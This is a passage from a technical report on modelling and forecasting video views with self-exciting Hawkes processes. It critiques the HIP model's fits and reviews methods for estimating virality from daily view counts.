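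HIP still made much better use of the future shares than the regression, whose error fell by only 0.13 points when they were included. This is likely because HIP estimates the number of views per share separately for each video, while the regression applies the same coefficients to all videos. A simpler model would multiply each video's future shares by its past ratio of views to shares. Without a comparison to that model, it's unclear how much of HIP's accuracy depends on self-excitation.

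### An endogenous response of 10^72

*Expecting to be HIP* uses a video explaining a brain disorder as its main example of hidden potential. In its first 90 days, the video had 36 shares and 15,687 views, which put it at the 6th percentile. In the next 30 days, it had 229 shares and 2.42 million views, and it rose to the 95th percentile. Rizoiu says in a blog post that HIP had identified it as highly viral before its success.

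The fit to the first 90 days gave μ = 119 and A = 6.94 × 10^72, a response no real audience could produce. The fit is supercritical, so A is actually infinite, and the computed sum is finite only because the calculation stops after 10,000 days. Views grow by only a little under 2% a day in this fit, but that doubles them about every six weeks and produces numbers of this size after 27 years. A supercritical fit can therefore still give a reasonable forecast for the next month, but its A does not indicate how far a video will spread.

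The rise is also hard to explain if each share has a fixed effect on views. The video had about 440 views per share in the first 90 days and about 10,600 in the next 30, even though the later shares had less time to take effect. Something other than the recorded number of shares must have changed, such as who was sharing the video or where.

The video's inclusion in the dataset also depended on shares it received after day 90. A video needed 100 shares by day 120 to qualify, and this one had 36 by day 90. A similar video that stayed at 36 shares would have been left out, so the example doesn't show how often HIP assigns great potential to videos that nobody ever discovers.

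Rizoiu and Xie call the total yield "viral potential", and some of their values are just as implausible. They compare two videos with yields of about 126,000 views per share. One had 6,192 shares in 120 days and reached the 85th percentile, the same as the gaming video with 634,370 views. At that yield, its shares would eventually bring in about 780 million views, over a thousand times the gaming video's count. The other had 162 shares and stayed at the 15th percentile. When they simulated the second video with the first one's promotion, it became about as popular as the first. Because the second video never actually received those shares, this result only illustrates what the model assumes.

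Such fits look harmless when error is measured in percentiles. Multiplying the brain video's 229 later shares by HIP's fitted yield gives a forecast of roughly 10^77 views, which puts the video at the 100th percentile. The video actually reached the 95th, so the error is only five percentile points.

The same thing can happen when the task is to identify sudden successes. Rizoiu and Xie tried to pick out the 33 videos that rose by more than 20 percentile points between day 90 and day 120. They scored each method by the chance that it ranks a random riser above a random video from the rest, so guessing scores 0.5. The yield alone scored 0.60. Multiplying it by the actual future shares raised the score to 0.79, and adding the video's position at day 90 raised it to 0.91.

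With the threshold set to flag 5% of the other videos, the best method caught 66% of the risers, or about 22 correct alarms against 685 false ones. The method requires knowing next month's shares. Of the three inputs, only the yield describes a video's hidden potential, and it adds little on its own.

### When to promote

If the model is right, the timing of promotion doesn't affect a video's total views in the long run. A campaign of 600 shares for a video with a yield of 800 views per share brings 480,000 views, whether the shares come all at once or months apart. Timing matters only if the campaign has a deadline. Rizoiu and Xie define a video's maturity time as the number of days until 95% of the views from one share have arrived. They simulated 600 shares for each of three videos, all with yields of about 800, and placed the shares on the first day of a 90-day campaign, on the last day,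 or evenly across the 90 days.

| Maturity time | Result after 120 days |
|---|---|
| 7 days | All three schedules reach the same percentile |
| 113 days | Even promotion reaches the same percentile as early promotion |
| 1,360 days | Early promotion is ahead, and the others do not catch up |

The percentiles come in steps of 2.5 points, so schedules in the same step can still differ in views. For the second video, early and even promotion fall in the same step, which runs from 574,007 to 762,478 views.

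Promoting a video early costs more because the advertiser gives up interest on the money. Rizoiu and Xie therefore recommend late promotion for videos that respond quickly and early promotion for those that respond slowly. But at an annual interest rate of 5%, paying 90 days earlier adds only about 1.2% to the cost. The price of advertising space, or the usefulness of having the views sooner, would usually matter more than this interest.

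Rizoiu and Xie also simulated a video with steady daily promotion and refitted HIP without the promotion data. The fitted memory became longer and the viral potential higher. They offer this as an explanation for why advertisers promote products at regular intervals. The result also shows that, as in Filimonov and Sornette's market simulations, an outside influence missing from the data looks like self-excitation. A video with a high yield may therefore have had a publicity campaign that nobody recorded.

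HIP's allowance for unseen influence is too simple to prevent this. Mishra, Rizoiu and Xie (2018), in *Modeling Popularity in Asynchronous Social Media Streams with Recurrent Neural Networks*, used HIP to simulate views from two promotion series, one random and one with a weekly cycle, but gave the fitting methods only the random series. HIP's estimate of the hidden influence fell sharply at first and then stayed nearly constant, close to zero, because γ and η allow no other shape. A recurrent neural network, which carries a learned summary of past days forward, recovered the weekly cycle. A larger network that also used the times of individual tweets had a mean error 17% lower than HIP's on the same 13,738 videos, again with the actual future promotion as input.

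The network can also show diminishing returns, which a linear model rules out. Its median response fell only from 263 views per share for one share to 259 for ten, so linearity may be a good approximation for small campaigns. But the network, too, learned this from ordinary sharing. All these recommendations assume that people respond to a paid promotion as they do to a friend's post. Rizoiu and Xie acknowledge this assumption and leave it for future work. Testing it would require promoting randomly selected videos and comparing them with the rest.

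### Forecasting the promotion as well

A model that does not know future shares and tweets has to forecast them along with the views. One candidate is a multivariate Hawkes process, in which events of one kind can trigger events of another. A view can lead to a share, a share to a tweet, and a tweet to more views, so the model does not need HIP's awkward assumption that shares come from outside the audience. *Linking Across Data Granularity* (2021) describes how to fit such a process when only some of the data are interval-censored, so a forecaster could combine daily view counts with the exact times of tweets.

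## What daily counts conceal

A view at 00:10 and a view at 23:50 add the same amount to a day's total, but the later one will trigger most of its follow-on views after midnight. Daily totals don't show this difference or any clustering of views within the day. How much this harms a forecast depends on how quickly viewers react relative to the length of the counting interval, and on what the forecaster wants to know.

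### What platforms disclose in 2026

YouTube gives channel owners daily totals, and one day is the shortest period listed in *Dimensions*, its reference page for the interface that owners' software uses to request statistics. Days run from midnight to midnight Pacific time, so the clock changes make one day each year 23 hours long and another 25. Owners can also split each day's views by source, such as advertisements, links on other websites, search and related-video lists.

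Outsiders get only the current value of the public view counter, as the marketing trade site PPC Land explains in *Explaining YouTube views* (2026). To build a history, they have to record the counter repeatedly and subtract successive readings. Hourly readings would give finer data than the owner's reports, if YouTube updates the counter that often. But developers may normally store these numbers for only 30 days. Under YouTube's *Derived metrics policy*, approved analytics services may keep view counts for up to 36 months. Developers who have passed YouTube's audit have been able to apply for this approval since June 1, 2026.

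TikTok also supplies a running total, according to its *Research API codebook*. It allows researchers 1,000 requests a day, each covering up to 100 videos, which is enough to check 100,000 videos once a day or about 4,000 every hour. The counts may be too low. In *Harnessing big data hindered by bias*, Bai and Gu (2026) examined 6,373 videos from 14 American and British creators and found that TikTok's research interface gave systematically lower view counts than other sources.

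X still supplies individual posts, so a forecaster can get exact times for posts that link to a video, but cost is the main obstacle. Duong (2026) reports in *X replaces its $200 entry-level API plan with a pay-per-use model* that X replaced its flat-rate plans with payment by use in April 2026. X's *How billing works* caps these plans at 2 million posts a month. At that rate, collecting the 3.2 billion tweets and retweets in SEISMIC's one month of data would take 133 years. Larger projects need an enterprise contract.

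YouTube has also changed what counts as a view. Since August 24, 2026, it has counted a view from the first frame in every format, even if the video only starts playing because someone's cursor is resting on its thumbnail (YouTube, 2026). It made a similar change to Shorts, its short vertical videos, on March 31, 2025. According to PPC Land's *YouTube counts views from the first frame across all formats* (2026), YouTube has not said how much the counts will rise or mentioned revising old ones. A series that spans August 24, 2026 therefore combines two different measures.

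YouTube still reports the old measure to channel owners, under the name "engaged views". It's not entirely clear that engaged views solve the problem for long videos. PPC Land found a Help Center page on which engaged views and views were the same for everything except Shorts. YouTube distinguished the two in all formats in an announcement two days later, so the page may have been out of date. The break remains for outsiders who record the public counter.

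### Why the exact likelihood is out of reach

With daily totals, a researcher has to add up the likelihood for known event times over every arrangement of events that would give the same totals. For a single interval of length Δ with two views, this means

P(2 views) = ∫∫ λ(t₁) λ(t₂) e^(−∫λ(t)dt) dt₁ dt₂, over all times with 0 < t₁ < t₂ < Δ.

The intensity λ(t₂) depends on how long ago the first view happened, so the integral does not separate into simpler parts. Each additional view adds another integral, so a video with 1,000 views a day for 90 days requires 90,000 integrals.

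Rounding the times to the hour does not help much, because ten views can fall into the 24 hours of a day in about 93 million ways. The next day's views depend on which of these occurred, so the days must be considered together, and two days with ten views each have nearly 9 quadrillion combinations.

A Poisson process avoids the problem because its counts on different days are independent, so the likelihood is a product with one simple term per day. In a Hawkes process, the expected count for the next day depends on when views occurred during the current day. With n = 0.8 and exponentially distributed delays averaging ten minutes, a view at noon triggers practically nothing the next day, while a view ten minutes before midnight directly triggers 0.29 views on average after midnight.

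*Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* (2025) calls the likelihood of a Hawkes process observed only as counts "analytically intractable". The usual way to handle missing data is to average over the missing values, given the data and a trial set of parameters. Here the missing values are the event times, and Cheysson and Lang (2020) point out in *Spectral Estimation of Hawkes Processes from Count Data* that no closed formula exists for their distribution given the counts.

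A cruder remedy is to scatter each day's views at random over the day and treat the invented times as real. *Linking Across Data Granularity* warns that this can create false interactions between series and takes too much computation for videos with millions of views a day. Scattering the views also removes any clustering that quick word of mouth produced within the day.

Another option is to model the counts directly. *Spatio-temporal coarse-grained Hawkes processes* (Uda and Koyama, 2026) does this for earthquakes. It calculates how far its model's mean and covariances between counts differ from those of a true Hawkes process as the intervals become very short. This supports using such a model when intervals are short compared with the delays between events and those they trigger, but it doesn't show that the model works for daily totals when reactions take ten minutes.

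Better computation would only solve part of the problem, because even the exact likelihood could not recover information that the totals do not contain.

### Two explanations for the same totals

This example is an original calculation. One video gets 200 outside views a day, with n = 0.8 and exponentially distributed delays averaging ten minutes. Each outside view leads to five views on average, including itself, so the video averages 1,000 views a day. Another video has the same daily average, but all its views come from outside because nobody shares it.

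| | Shared video | Unshared video |
|---|---|---|
| Outside views per day | 200 | 1,000 |
| Branching ratio n | 0.8 | 0 |
| Expected daily total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Standard deviation of the daily total | 155 | 32 |
| Expected views from 1,000 extra outside views | 5,000 | 1,000 |

A forecaster cannot tell the two videos apart by their average daily totals. *Estimating the Hawkes process from a discretely observed sample path* (2024) notes the general problem for methods that fit only the average behaviour of a stationary process. Many combinations of b and n give the same average, b/(1 − n).

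Changes in outside interest hardly help to separate the explanations when reactions are this quick. If outside views arrive evenly through the day, then of the five views that each one leads to, 4.86 come on the same day and 0.14, or about 3%, on the next. So however the shared video's outside views rise and fall, a video with no sharing and five times as many outside views each day would have almost the same expected daily counts.

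### What the fluctuations reveal

The shared video's totals do fluctuate more, because its views come in clusters. Laub and colleagues give the mean and variance of interval counts for an exponential kernel with a constant background rate. Dividing the variance by the mean gives

variance / mean = k + (1 − k)(1 − e^(−ρΔ)) / (ρΔ),

where k = 1/(1 − n)², and ρ = ω(1 − n) is the net decay rate that appeared in the Facebook forecasts.

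A very short interval almost never contains more than one view, so the variance-to-mean ratio of its count is close to 1, as in a Poisson process. Most trees fall entirely within a very long interval, so its count is the sum of the sizes S of a Poisson number of trees, and the variance-to-mean ratio is the average of S² divided by the average of S. Since S has mean 1/(1 − n) and variance n/(1 − n)³, the ratio is 1/(1 − n)², which is k. The timing of views within a tree no longer matters, so the decay rate ω drops out. The branching ratio is visible only as overdispersion, meaning variance in excess of the mean.

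For the shared video, k is 25 and ρΔ is 28.8, so the ratio is 24.2, compared with 1 for the unshared video. If the outside rate were constant, a month of daily totals would be enough to distinguish the two videos easily, and Hardiman and Bouchaud's shortcut would give an n of 0.80 for the shared one.

But a fluctuating outside rate also produces overdispersion. Suppose the unshared video's outside rate averages m views a day and varies independently from day to day, with a standard deviation equal to a fraction v of its average. The variance-to-mean ratio is then 1 + v²m. At 1,000 views a day, a variation of 15% gives a ratio of 24, the same as the shared video's. At 10,000 views a day, a variation of 5% is enough to reach that ratio. The difference between weekdays and weekends could easily exceed 5%.

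Changing the definition of a view can have the same effect. If a new definition raises an unshared video's recorded views from 10,000 to 12,000 a day halfway through the record, the shortcut gives n = 0.90 (also an original calculation).

Correlations between days would add little evidence in practice. Laub and colleagues' covariance formula gives a correlation of only 0.017 between the shared video's totals on consecutive days. Distinguishing this from zero would take about 13,500 days, or 37 years, of steady conditions. Hourly totals would be far more useful, since their correlation from one hour to the next is 0.44. A forecaster would still have to remove the daily rhythm, because busy evenings and quiet nights also make the totals of neighbouring hours similar.

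### When reactions take days

Daily totals contain much more information if reactions are slow. Cheysson and Lang calculate the share of directly triggered events that fall in the same interval as the event that triggered them. For an exponential kernel, it is

1 − (1 − e^(−ωΔ)) / (ωΔ).

The table applies this formula and those of Laub and colleagues to daily totals with n = 0.8. The values are original calculations.

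| Mean delay | Triggered on the same day | Variance / mean | Correlation between consecutive days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 99% | 24.2 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 96% | 20.0 | 0.12 |
| 6 hours | 75% | 8.5 | 0.54 |
| 1 day | 37% | 3.2 | 0.61 |
| 10 days | 5% | 1.2 | 0.19 |

With a mean delay of one day, the correlation between counts on adjacent days is 0.61, and it falls by 18% with each additional day between them. The rate of decline gives ρ, and the variance-to-mean ratio then helps to separate n from ω.

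The difference is clearer after an outside shock. If 1,000 people arrive at the start of a day and the mean delay is one day, the expected totals are 1,725 views on that day and 594, 486 and 398 on the next three. A forecaster can extend this decline back to the first day, infer that about 1,000 of its views came from outside, and calculate n from the rest. With a ten-minute delay, the same shock brings about 5,000 views on the first day and practically none afterwards. 5,000 outside visitors who shared nothing would produce the same daily counts. Even with slow reactions, the forecaster has to assume that outside interest ended after the shock, because news coverage that fades by 18% a day would leave a similar tail.

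In a test on real data, Cheysson and Lang fitted a Hawkes process to weekly measles case counts in Tokyo from August 2012 onwards. They used a bell-shaped curve for the delay between cases and allowed negative delays, because doctors sometimes diagnose a patient after diagnosing the people that patient infected. The fitted delay averaged 9.8 days, with a standard deviation of 5.9 days, and n was 0.72. With these values, only about 14% of direct infections fall in the same week as the case that caused them.

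The results were plausible. The incubation period of measles averages 10 to 12 days. The fit implies that 28% of cases came from outside, while a separate study found that 23 of 106 cases in Japan in 2016 (22%) were imported. This comparison is loose because the study covered the whole country in a single year, but weekly totals seem detailed enough for a disease that takes more than a week to spread from one person to the next.

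Online reactions are harder to categorize because some are quick and others very slow. With the power-law kernel used earlier to illustrate decay on YouTube (θ = 0.4 and c = 10 minutes), half of the direct reactions come within 47 minutes, while 14% take more than a day. Daily totals show the slow reactions, but the slow reactions alone are not enough to determine n.

Very different branching ratios (n) can produce nearly the same expected daily curve after the first few days. For example, one outside view at n = 0.8 and c = 10 minutes leads to an expected total of five views, as do 2.5 outside views at n = 0.5 and c = 5 hours 20 minutes. Helmstetter and Sornette's formula puts the changeover to steeper decay at 14 hours in both cases. At delays much longer than c, the response depends only on the expected total, the changeover time and θ, which are the same in both cases. This comparison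 is an original calculation from their formula.

Very long memory also makes n harder to estimate from counts. In Cheysson and Lang's simulations, estimates from counts improved steadily with longer records at θ = 1.5 and 2.5. At θ = 0.5, they improved little over the record lengths tested, although estimates from exact event times did improve. Crane and Sornette's value of θ for YouTube, 0.4, implies an even heavier tail.

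### Which forecasts survive

If conditions stay the same, forecasting total views does not require knowing why people watch. The shared and unshared videos can each be expected to get 30,000 views over the next 30 days. Daily totals even have an advantage here, because they average out the day-night cycle, which can be misread as self-excitation when a model is fitted to exact times.

*Linking Across Data Granularity* offers some evidence that such forecasts work. Its researchers used the first 90 days of data on 2,834 videos from HIP's dataset to predict views over the next 30 days, without knowing future promotion. They compared a model that treats tweets, like views and shares, as daily counts with one that uses the exact times of tweets. HIP had to assume that future promotion would equal an average of past promotion, weighted toward recent days.

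| Videos | Mean error, counts only | Mean error, exact tweet times | Mean error, HIP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample of 2,834 | 4.8% | 7.4% | 8.1% |
| 585 with more variable activity | 10.9% | 7.3% | 9.3% |

The errors are in percentiles, as in the original HIP test. Most videos in the random sample had little activity after day 90, so a model that predicts a smooth, flat curve did well. For videos whose views, shares and tweets had all varied more than usual between days 21 and 90, the model with exact tweet times was best and the counts-only model was worst. That suggests timing matters more when activity is changing. But the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of timing, because the two models also differ in whether an unexpected burst of tweets raises the forecast, and the researchers fitted the exact-time model only to videos with fewer than 1,000 tweets.

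Error bars are less reliable than the totals. The 30-day forecast for the shared video has a standard deviation of about 870 views, compared with 170 for the unshared one. A model that treats daily counts as Poisson gives the smaller figure for both. *Linking Across Data Granularity* describes a fast forecasting method that simulates only the tweets and then calculates the expected views. An error band based on these simulations omits the random variation in the views themselves.

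Measuring how much past totals fluctuated is a better approach, but it requires knowing how long the fluctuations last. A daily standard deviation of 155 views becomes about 850 for the 30-day total if each day's deviation is independent, but 4,650 if a recommendation raises or lowers views by the same amount every day of the month.

Measured virality can be too low or too high. If HIP had a record of every outside view of the shared video, it would attribute the same-day sharing to those views, estimating 4.86 direct views per outside view and an endogenous response A of only 1.03, when the true response is 5. Unrecorded promotion can raise the estimate, as it did in Rizoiu and Xie's simulation. The fitted response therefore does not show whether people are sharing a video, even when it is as high as the 10^72 that HIP fitted to the brain-disorder video.

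The effect of new promotion depends on which explanation is right, which cannot be determined from the past totals. An advertiser who buys 1,000 views can expect 5,000 in total for the shared video but only 1,000 for the unshared one, assuming people who arrive through an advertisement share as readily as others.

The advertiser could find out with an experiment, even with only daily totals. They could buy 200 views on each of ten randomly chosen days and compare the totals with those of ten ordinary days. The average total should rise by 1,000 views for the shared video and by 200 for the unshared one, with a standard error of at most 85. The channel owner could use YouTube's daily breakdown by source to count the views that came from advertisements. The experiment doesn't need exact view times or a Hawkes model, because the advertiser knows the number of outside views and the daily totals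 include the extra views.

Coarse data harms early forecasts most. HIP has six parameters per video, but a video's first week provides only seven daily totals. The first day's total is also a poor guide to how many views are still to come. Suppose that n is 0.8, the mean delay is six hours, and a video gets 1,000 views on its first day and no outside views afterwards. About 540 more views should follow after midnight if all 1,000 came around noon, and about 3,400 if they all came around 11 p.m. Hourly totals would distinguish these two cases, which have the same daily total. A typical tweet gets three quarters of its retweets within six hours, so most of its activity is over before the first daily total is available.

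## Recovering the parameters from counts

Researchers can't compute the exact likelihood of daily totals, so they estimate the branching ratio and the kernel with approximations. Every approximation assumes something about what happens within a day. Some methods ignore triggering within the day, others assign artificial times to the events, and others use only averages over all possible event times.

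The shared video from the previous section is a hard test for all of them. It gets 200 outside views a day, with n = 0.8 and delays averaging ten minutes, so almost all the sharing that follows an outside view happens on the same day.

### Ignoring triggering within an interval

The simplest method is the binned Poisson likelihood, which Shlomovich, Adams and colleagues (2020), in *A Monte Carlo EM Algorithm for the Parameter Estimation*, use as a benchmark. It holds the intensity constant within each interval, so that each count has a Poisson distribution whose mean depends only on earlier counts:

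log L = Σ [Nⱼ log(λⱼΔ) − λⱼΔ],

where Nⱼ is the count in interval j, Δ is the length of an interval, and λⱼ is the intensity calculated from earlier intervals.

The binned model takes little computation, but it doesn't allow an event to trigger another in the same interval. It replaces n, the area under the kernel, with the sum of the kernel's values one, two, three and more intervals after an event. If n is 0.9 and the delays are exponential with a mean of one interval, that sum is 0.52. Each outside event then leads to an average of 2.1 events, including itself, instead of ten (an original calculation). Fitting the binned model therefore distorts other parameters, such as the background rate, to make up for the missing events.

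Kirchner's method, published in 2017, doesn't require a choice of kernel shape. It approximates the Hawkes process by an integer-valued autoregression, a model in which each event produces a random number of events in each later interval. It then regresses each count on the previous p counts by least squares. The coefficients divided by Δ estimate the kernel at delays of one interval, two intervals and so on, and the sum of the coefficients estimates n.

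The approximation becomes exact only as the intervals shrink to zero. The table shows the estimates the regression would give with unlimited daily data, constant outside interest and enough past days as inputs. The values are original calculations for exponential delays, using the variance and covariance formulas of Laub and colleagues.

| Mean delay | True n | n from the daily regression |
|---|---|---|
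| 10 minutes | 0.8 | 0.02 |
| 1 hour | 0.8 | 0.11 |
| 6 hours | 0.8 | 0.51 |
| 1 day | 0.8 | 0.72 |
| 10 days | 0.8 | 0.79 |

For the shared video, the regression would find almost no sharing, however long the record.

Short records cause a different problem. With 90 daily totals and the previous 30 days as inputs, the regression has only 60 equations for 31 unknowns. The method also doesn't constrain the estimated n to be below 1. In simulations by Shlomovich and colleagues, some of the method's estimates were wrong by factors of ten.

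### Using the size of the fluctuations

Sharing within a day makes the daily totals fluctuate more, and several methods use this to recover the parameters. For the exponential kernel, Laub and colleagues describe moment matching, which means looking for the b, n and ω that would produce the measured mean and variance of the counts and the covariance between intervals.

Cheysson and Lang's spectral method uses the covariances at all lags together. It splits the series of counts into slow and fast cycles and compares the strength of each cycle with what the Hawkes model predicts. Before any grouping into intervals, the model's spectrum at frequency f is

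S(f) = r / |1 − n H(f)|²,

where r is the average event rate and H is the Fourier transform of the delay density h. For very slow cycles, H is 1 and the spectrum is r/(1 − n)². For very fast cycles, H approaches 0 and the spectrum falls to r, as in a Poisson process. The height at slow frequencies therefore reveals n, and the frequency at which the spectrum falls reveals how quickly people react. After adjusting S for the grouping into intervals, one chooses the parameters that minimise

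Σ [log S(f) + I(f)/S(f)],

where I(f) is the strength of the cycle in the data. This criterion is called the Whittle likelihood.

Daily totals cannot resolve cycles shorter than two days. Over cycles of two days or longer, the shared video's spectrum falls only from 25.0 to 23.3 times that of a Poisson process with the same mean (an original calculation). The method would therefore recover n from the spectrum's height but give little information about the delay.

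According to *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process*, the spectral estimates converge to the true values as the record grows, but the method is valid only for equal intervals and a constant background rate. YouTube's 23-hour and 25-hour days make the intervals only slightly unequal. Changing outside interest is a serious problem because it makes the background rate vary, and slow variation strengthens the slow cycles just as a high n does.

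Koyama's coarse-grained Hawkes process, from 2025, repairs the autoregression by putting back the triggering within an interval. Uda and Koyama extended it in 2026 to counts by both time and place. For a single series, the model's expected count is

bΔ + φ₁Nⱼ₋₁ + φ₂Nⱼ₋₂ + … + φ₀Nⱼ.

The coefficients are averages of the kernel over pairs of intervals, assuming events fall at uniformly random times within each interval. The last term, which the binned Poisson model lacks, covers events triggered in the current interval. The coefficients add up to exactly n.

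Nⱼ appears in its own expected value, so we solve for it. Given the past, the mean count is (bΔ + φ₁Nⱼ₋₁ + …)/(1 − φ₀), and the variance is 1/(1 − φ₀)² times that mean. For the shared video, φ₀ is 0.794, so the variance is 23.7 times the mean, close to the true ratio of 24.2 (an original calculation).

Uda and Koyama fit the model by minimising a loss based on these means and variances. If the totals on different days are uncorrelated, the part of the loss that depends on φ₀ is, per day,

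(1 − φ₀)² × variance/mean − 2 log(1 − φ₀),

and its minimum is at φ₀ = 1 − √(mean/variance). This is Hardiman and Bouchaud's shortcut for the branching ratio (the derivation is original). The coarse-grained method therefore has the same weakness: day-to-day changes in outside interest raise its estimate of n.

In Uda and Koyama's numerical tests with n = 0.9, the errors in the model's covariances were 10 to 100 times smaller than those of the binned Poisson model, even for intervals about as long as the average delay. They also fitted an earthquake model to counts and scored it on the exact times and places of later earthquakes. Fitting it to 44,042 earthquakes in the Salton Sea region of California took 44 seconds, while the standard ETAS fit to exact data took about seven and a half hours on different hardware. But the model fitted to counts scored −2.7 (higher is better), below ETAS at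 0.0 and two of three neural models trained on exact data.

### Filling in the missing times

Monte Carlo EM (expectation-maximisation) alternates between simulating possible event times and estimating the parameters. Starting from trial parameters, it generates several sets of event times that match the counts and weights each set by how plausible it is under a Hawkes process with those parameters. It then finds the parameters that maximise the weighted average of the likelihood used when event times are known, and repeats both steps with the new parameters.

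Plausible event times are hard to generate. Shlomovich and colleagues found that scattering events uniformly gives weights too small to compute when activity is high. Instead, they go through the intervals in order and choose the times that maximise an approximate probability density, given the events already placed. A 2022 version by the same group handles several types of event. Choosing the most probable times rather than drawing them at random leaves out part of the variation that real histories would have.

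In the 2020 simulations, Monte Carlo EM was less biased than the binned Poisson likelihood or Kirchner's regression. But the simulations used only 20 histories per parameter set, and the parameters imply an average of about 0.2 to 1.1 events per unit of time. Most intervals were one unit long, so they contained little triggering to reconstruct.

Schneider and Weber's 2023 paper, *Estimation of Self-Exciting Point Processes from Time-Censored Data*, describes recursive identification with sample correction (RISC). The method simulates a complete history, corrects it to match the observed counts, re-estimates the parameters and repeats the process. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* reports that the corrections introduce some bias and that RISC performs about as well as Monte Carlo EM.

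Lambe, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Parametric inference for the discretely observed multivariate Hawkes process*, use random histories to estimate the likelihood itself. Their method, a form of particle MCMC (Markov chain Monte Carlo), works as follows for one type of event:

1. Make J copies of the history so far. In each copy, scatter the next interval's N events at uniformly random times.
2. Give each copy the weight (Δᴺ/N!) × Π λ(tᵢ) × e^(−∫λ(t)dt), where the product runs over the new events and the integral over the interval.
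3. Use the average weight as an estimate of the probability of this count, given the earlier ones.
4. If a few copies have nearly all the weight, redraw the copies in proportion to their weights. Then go on to the next interval.

If the intensity were constant, every copy would have the same weight, the Poisson probability of N events. With self-excitation, copies with suitably clustered events get higher weights.

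Multiplying the averages for all intervals gives an estimate of the likelihood. The estimate is noisy but correct on average. A second algorithm proposes small random changes to the parameters and accepts or rejects each one by comparing estimated likelihoods. Because the estimates are correct on average, the accepted values settle into the distribution that the exact likelihood would give, even with few copies. Their spread provides error bars, which the published versions of Monte Carlo EM and the coarse-grained method lack.

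Neural estimators do most of the computation in advance. *Neural Networks for Parameter Estimation of the Discretely Observed Hawkes Process* draws many sets of parameters from a plausible range, simulates a history for each and reduces it to counts. It then trains a neural network to estimate the parameters from a summary of the counts.

For the main summary, the researchers invent event times once and fit a Hawkes process to them. This gives a crude, biased estimate, but the network can learn the bias because it is trained on thousands of simulated histories whose true parameters are known. For kernels other than the exponential, the researchers add estimates from an autoregression of the counts. The network outputs a central estimate and the two ends of an error interval.

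The method's reported accuracy is similar to that of particle MCMC, and it needs far less computation once the network has been trained. It can also handle unequal intervals and a changing background rate. But the training histories have to include the kinds of change that occur in real data. If they all have a steady background rate, the network won't learn to attribute a jump in views to anything except sharing.

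### A test with known parameters

Lambe and colleagues simulated 500 histories of a Hawkes process with two types of event and exponential kernels. Events of each type could trigger events of both types, and the two types together averaged about 10.5 events per unit of time. They grouped the events into intervals of 0.1, 0.5 and 1 unit and compared particle MCMC estimates from the grouped data with fits to the exact times.

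The table gives results for histories 800 units long. The branching ratio η₁₁ (true value 0.6) is the average number of type 1 events that a type 1 event directly triggers, and β₁₂ (true value 0.5) is the average delay before a type 2 event triggers a type 1 event.

| Data | Standard error of η₁₁ | Average estimate of β₁₂ | Standard error of β₁₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact times | 0.029 | 0.507 | 0.105 |
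| Intervals of 0.1 | 0.029 | 0.521 | 0.116 |
| Intervals of 0.5 | 0.030 | 0.527 | 0.147 |
| Intervals of 1 | 0.033 | 0.547 | 0.219 |

Grouping the events into intervals of length 1 hardly affects the estimate of the branching ratio n but doubles the error of the estimated delay. This fits the earlier calculations, in which n could be estimated from the size of the fluctuations, but the delay only from correlations between intervals. The 95% confidence intervals for β₁₂ contained the true value in 92% of full-length histories and 87% of histories half as long. In the shorter histories, the standard error of β₁₂ rose to 0.415, nearly as large as the delay.

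The researchers also ran Monte Carlo EM, the coarse-grained method and a Bayesian method by Zhou and Papadogeorgou, which samples the hidden times and family trees along with the parameters. With intervals of 0.1, all three estimated the branching ratios well, though Monte Carlo EM's delay estimates were noticeably biased. With intervals of 1, Monte Carlo EM and the coarse-grained method gave clearly biased estimates of both branching ratios and delays. The Bayesian method was about as accurate as particle MCMC, with a slight bias in one delay.

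The coarse-grained method's parameter estimates are biased, even though Uda and Koyama found its covariances accurate at similar interval lengths. A small error in the covariances can evidently become a larger one in the parameters.

With intervals of 0.1, average running times were as follows:

| Method | Time per fit | Processor cores |
|---|---|---|
| Particle MCMC, 10 copies | 15 minutes | 10 |
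| Monte Carlo EM | 25 minutes | 10 |
| Coarse-grained method | 45 minutes | 10 |
| Zhou and Papadogeorgou | 4.5 hours | 1 |

The coarse-grained method was slow because the series had 8,000 short intervals. It would be very fast on 90 daily totals. The Bayesian method's running time is not directly comparable because its published code uses only one core.

### A video with a million views a day

This success does not carry over to a popular video with 90 daily totals, because the running time of particle MCMC depends mainly on the number of events and copies. Each simulated history had about 8,400 events, while the video has 90 million views. If the 15-minute running time grew in proportion, one fit would take about 110 days. That estimate assumes that ten copies are still enough and that the kernel is exponential, so that computation grows only in proportion to the number of events.

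Ten copies would not be enough if people react quickly. In the simulations with intervals of 1, between 43% and 55% of directly triggered events fell in a later interval. For a video with n = 0.8 and ten-minute delays, only 0.7% of directly triggered views fall on a later day, so nearly all the clustering is within a day. Uniformly scattered views almost never form such clusters, and a rough calculation made for this report suggests the method would need more than 10⁴⁰ copies for each day. A better way of proposing times could reduce this number, but the computer would still have to place 90 million views.

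More computing power would not solve the problem of changing outside interest. The simulations had a constant background rate, and the fitted model was the same one that had generated the data. At a million views a day, outside interest that varied by 0.5% from day to day would make an unshared video's daily totals fluctuate as much as those of a video with n = 0.8 and ten-minute delays (an original calculation). Methods that rely on fluctuations therefore become less reliable as videos become more popular, unless outside interest is known very precisely.

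Lambe and colleagues' method can let the background rate vary smoothly, as it did when they modelled terrorist attacks in Afghanistan and Pakistan. Those data suited the method, with 1,276 daily counts averaging less than one attack per region. A smooth curve can follow trends over months, but it can't capture the effect of a recommendation that doubles a video's views for one day.

A neural estimator would avoid the slow fit for each new video, but its training data would take a long time to generate, because a single training history for this video would contain about 90 million simulated views.

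### Fitting only the mean

Large counts are no problem for a method that never represents individual views. Rizoiu, Soen and colleagues (2022), in *Interval-censored Hawkes processes*, replace the Hawkes process with a Poisson process whose rate is ξ(t), the expected intensity used in HIP. They call it the Mean Behavior Poisson process. It has the same parameters as the Hawkes process and the same average behaviour, but its counts in different intervals are independent. The log-likelihood is therefore a simple sum,

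log L = Σ [Nⱼ log Ξⱼ − Ξⱼ],

where Ξⱼ is the integral of ξ(t) over interval j, in other words the expected count. (The formula leaves out terms that don't depend on the parameters.) The sum has 90 terms for 90 days, whether the video gets a hundred views a day or a million. The intervals can be unequal, and the background rate can change.

The formula resembles the binned Poisson likelihood, but its expected counts include triggering within the day and depend only on the parameters and the outside input. The binned model's expected counts depend on the observed counts of earlier days.

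HIP turns out to be a special case. Rizoiu and colleagues show this with a family of loss functions called Bregman divergences,

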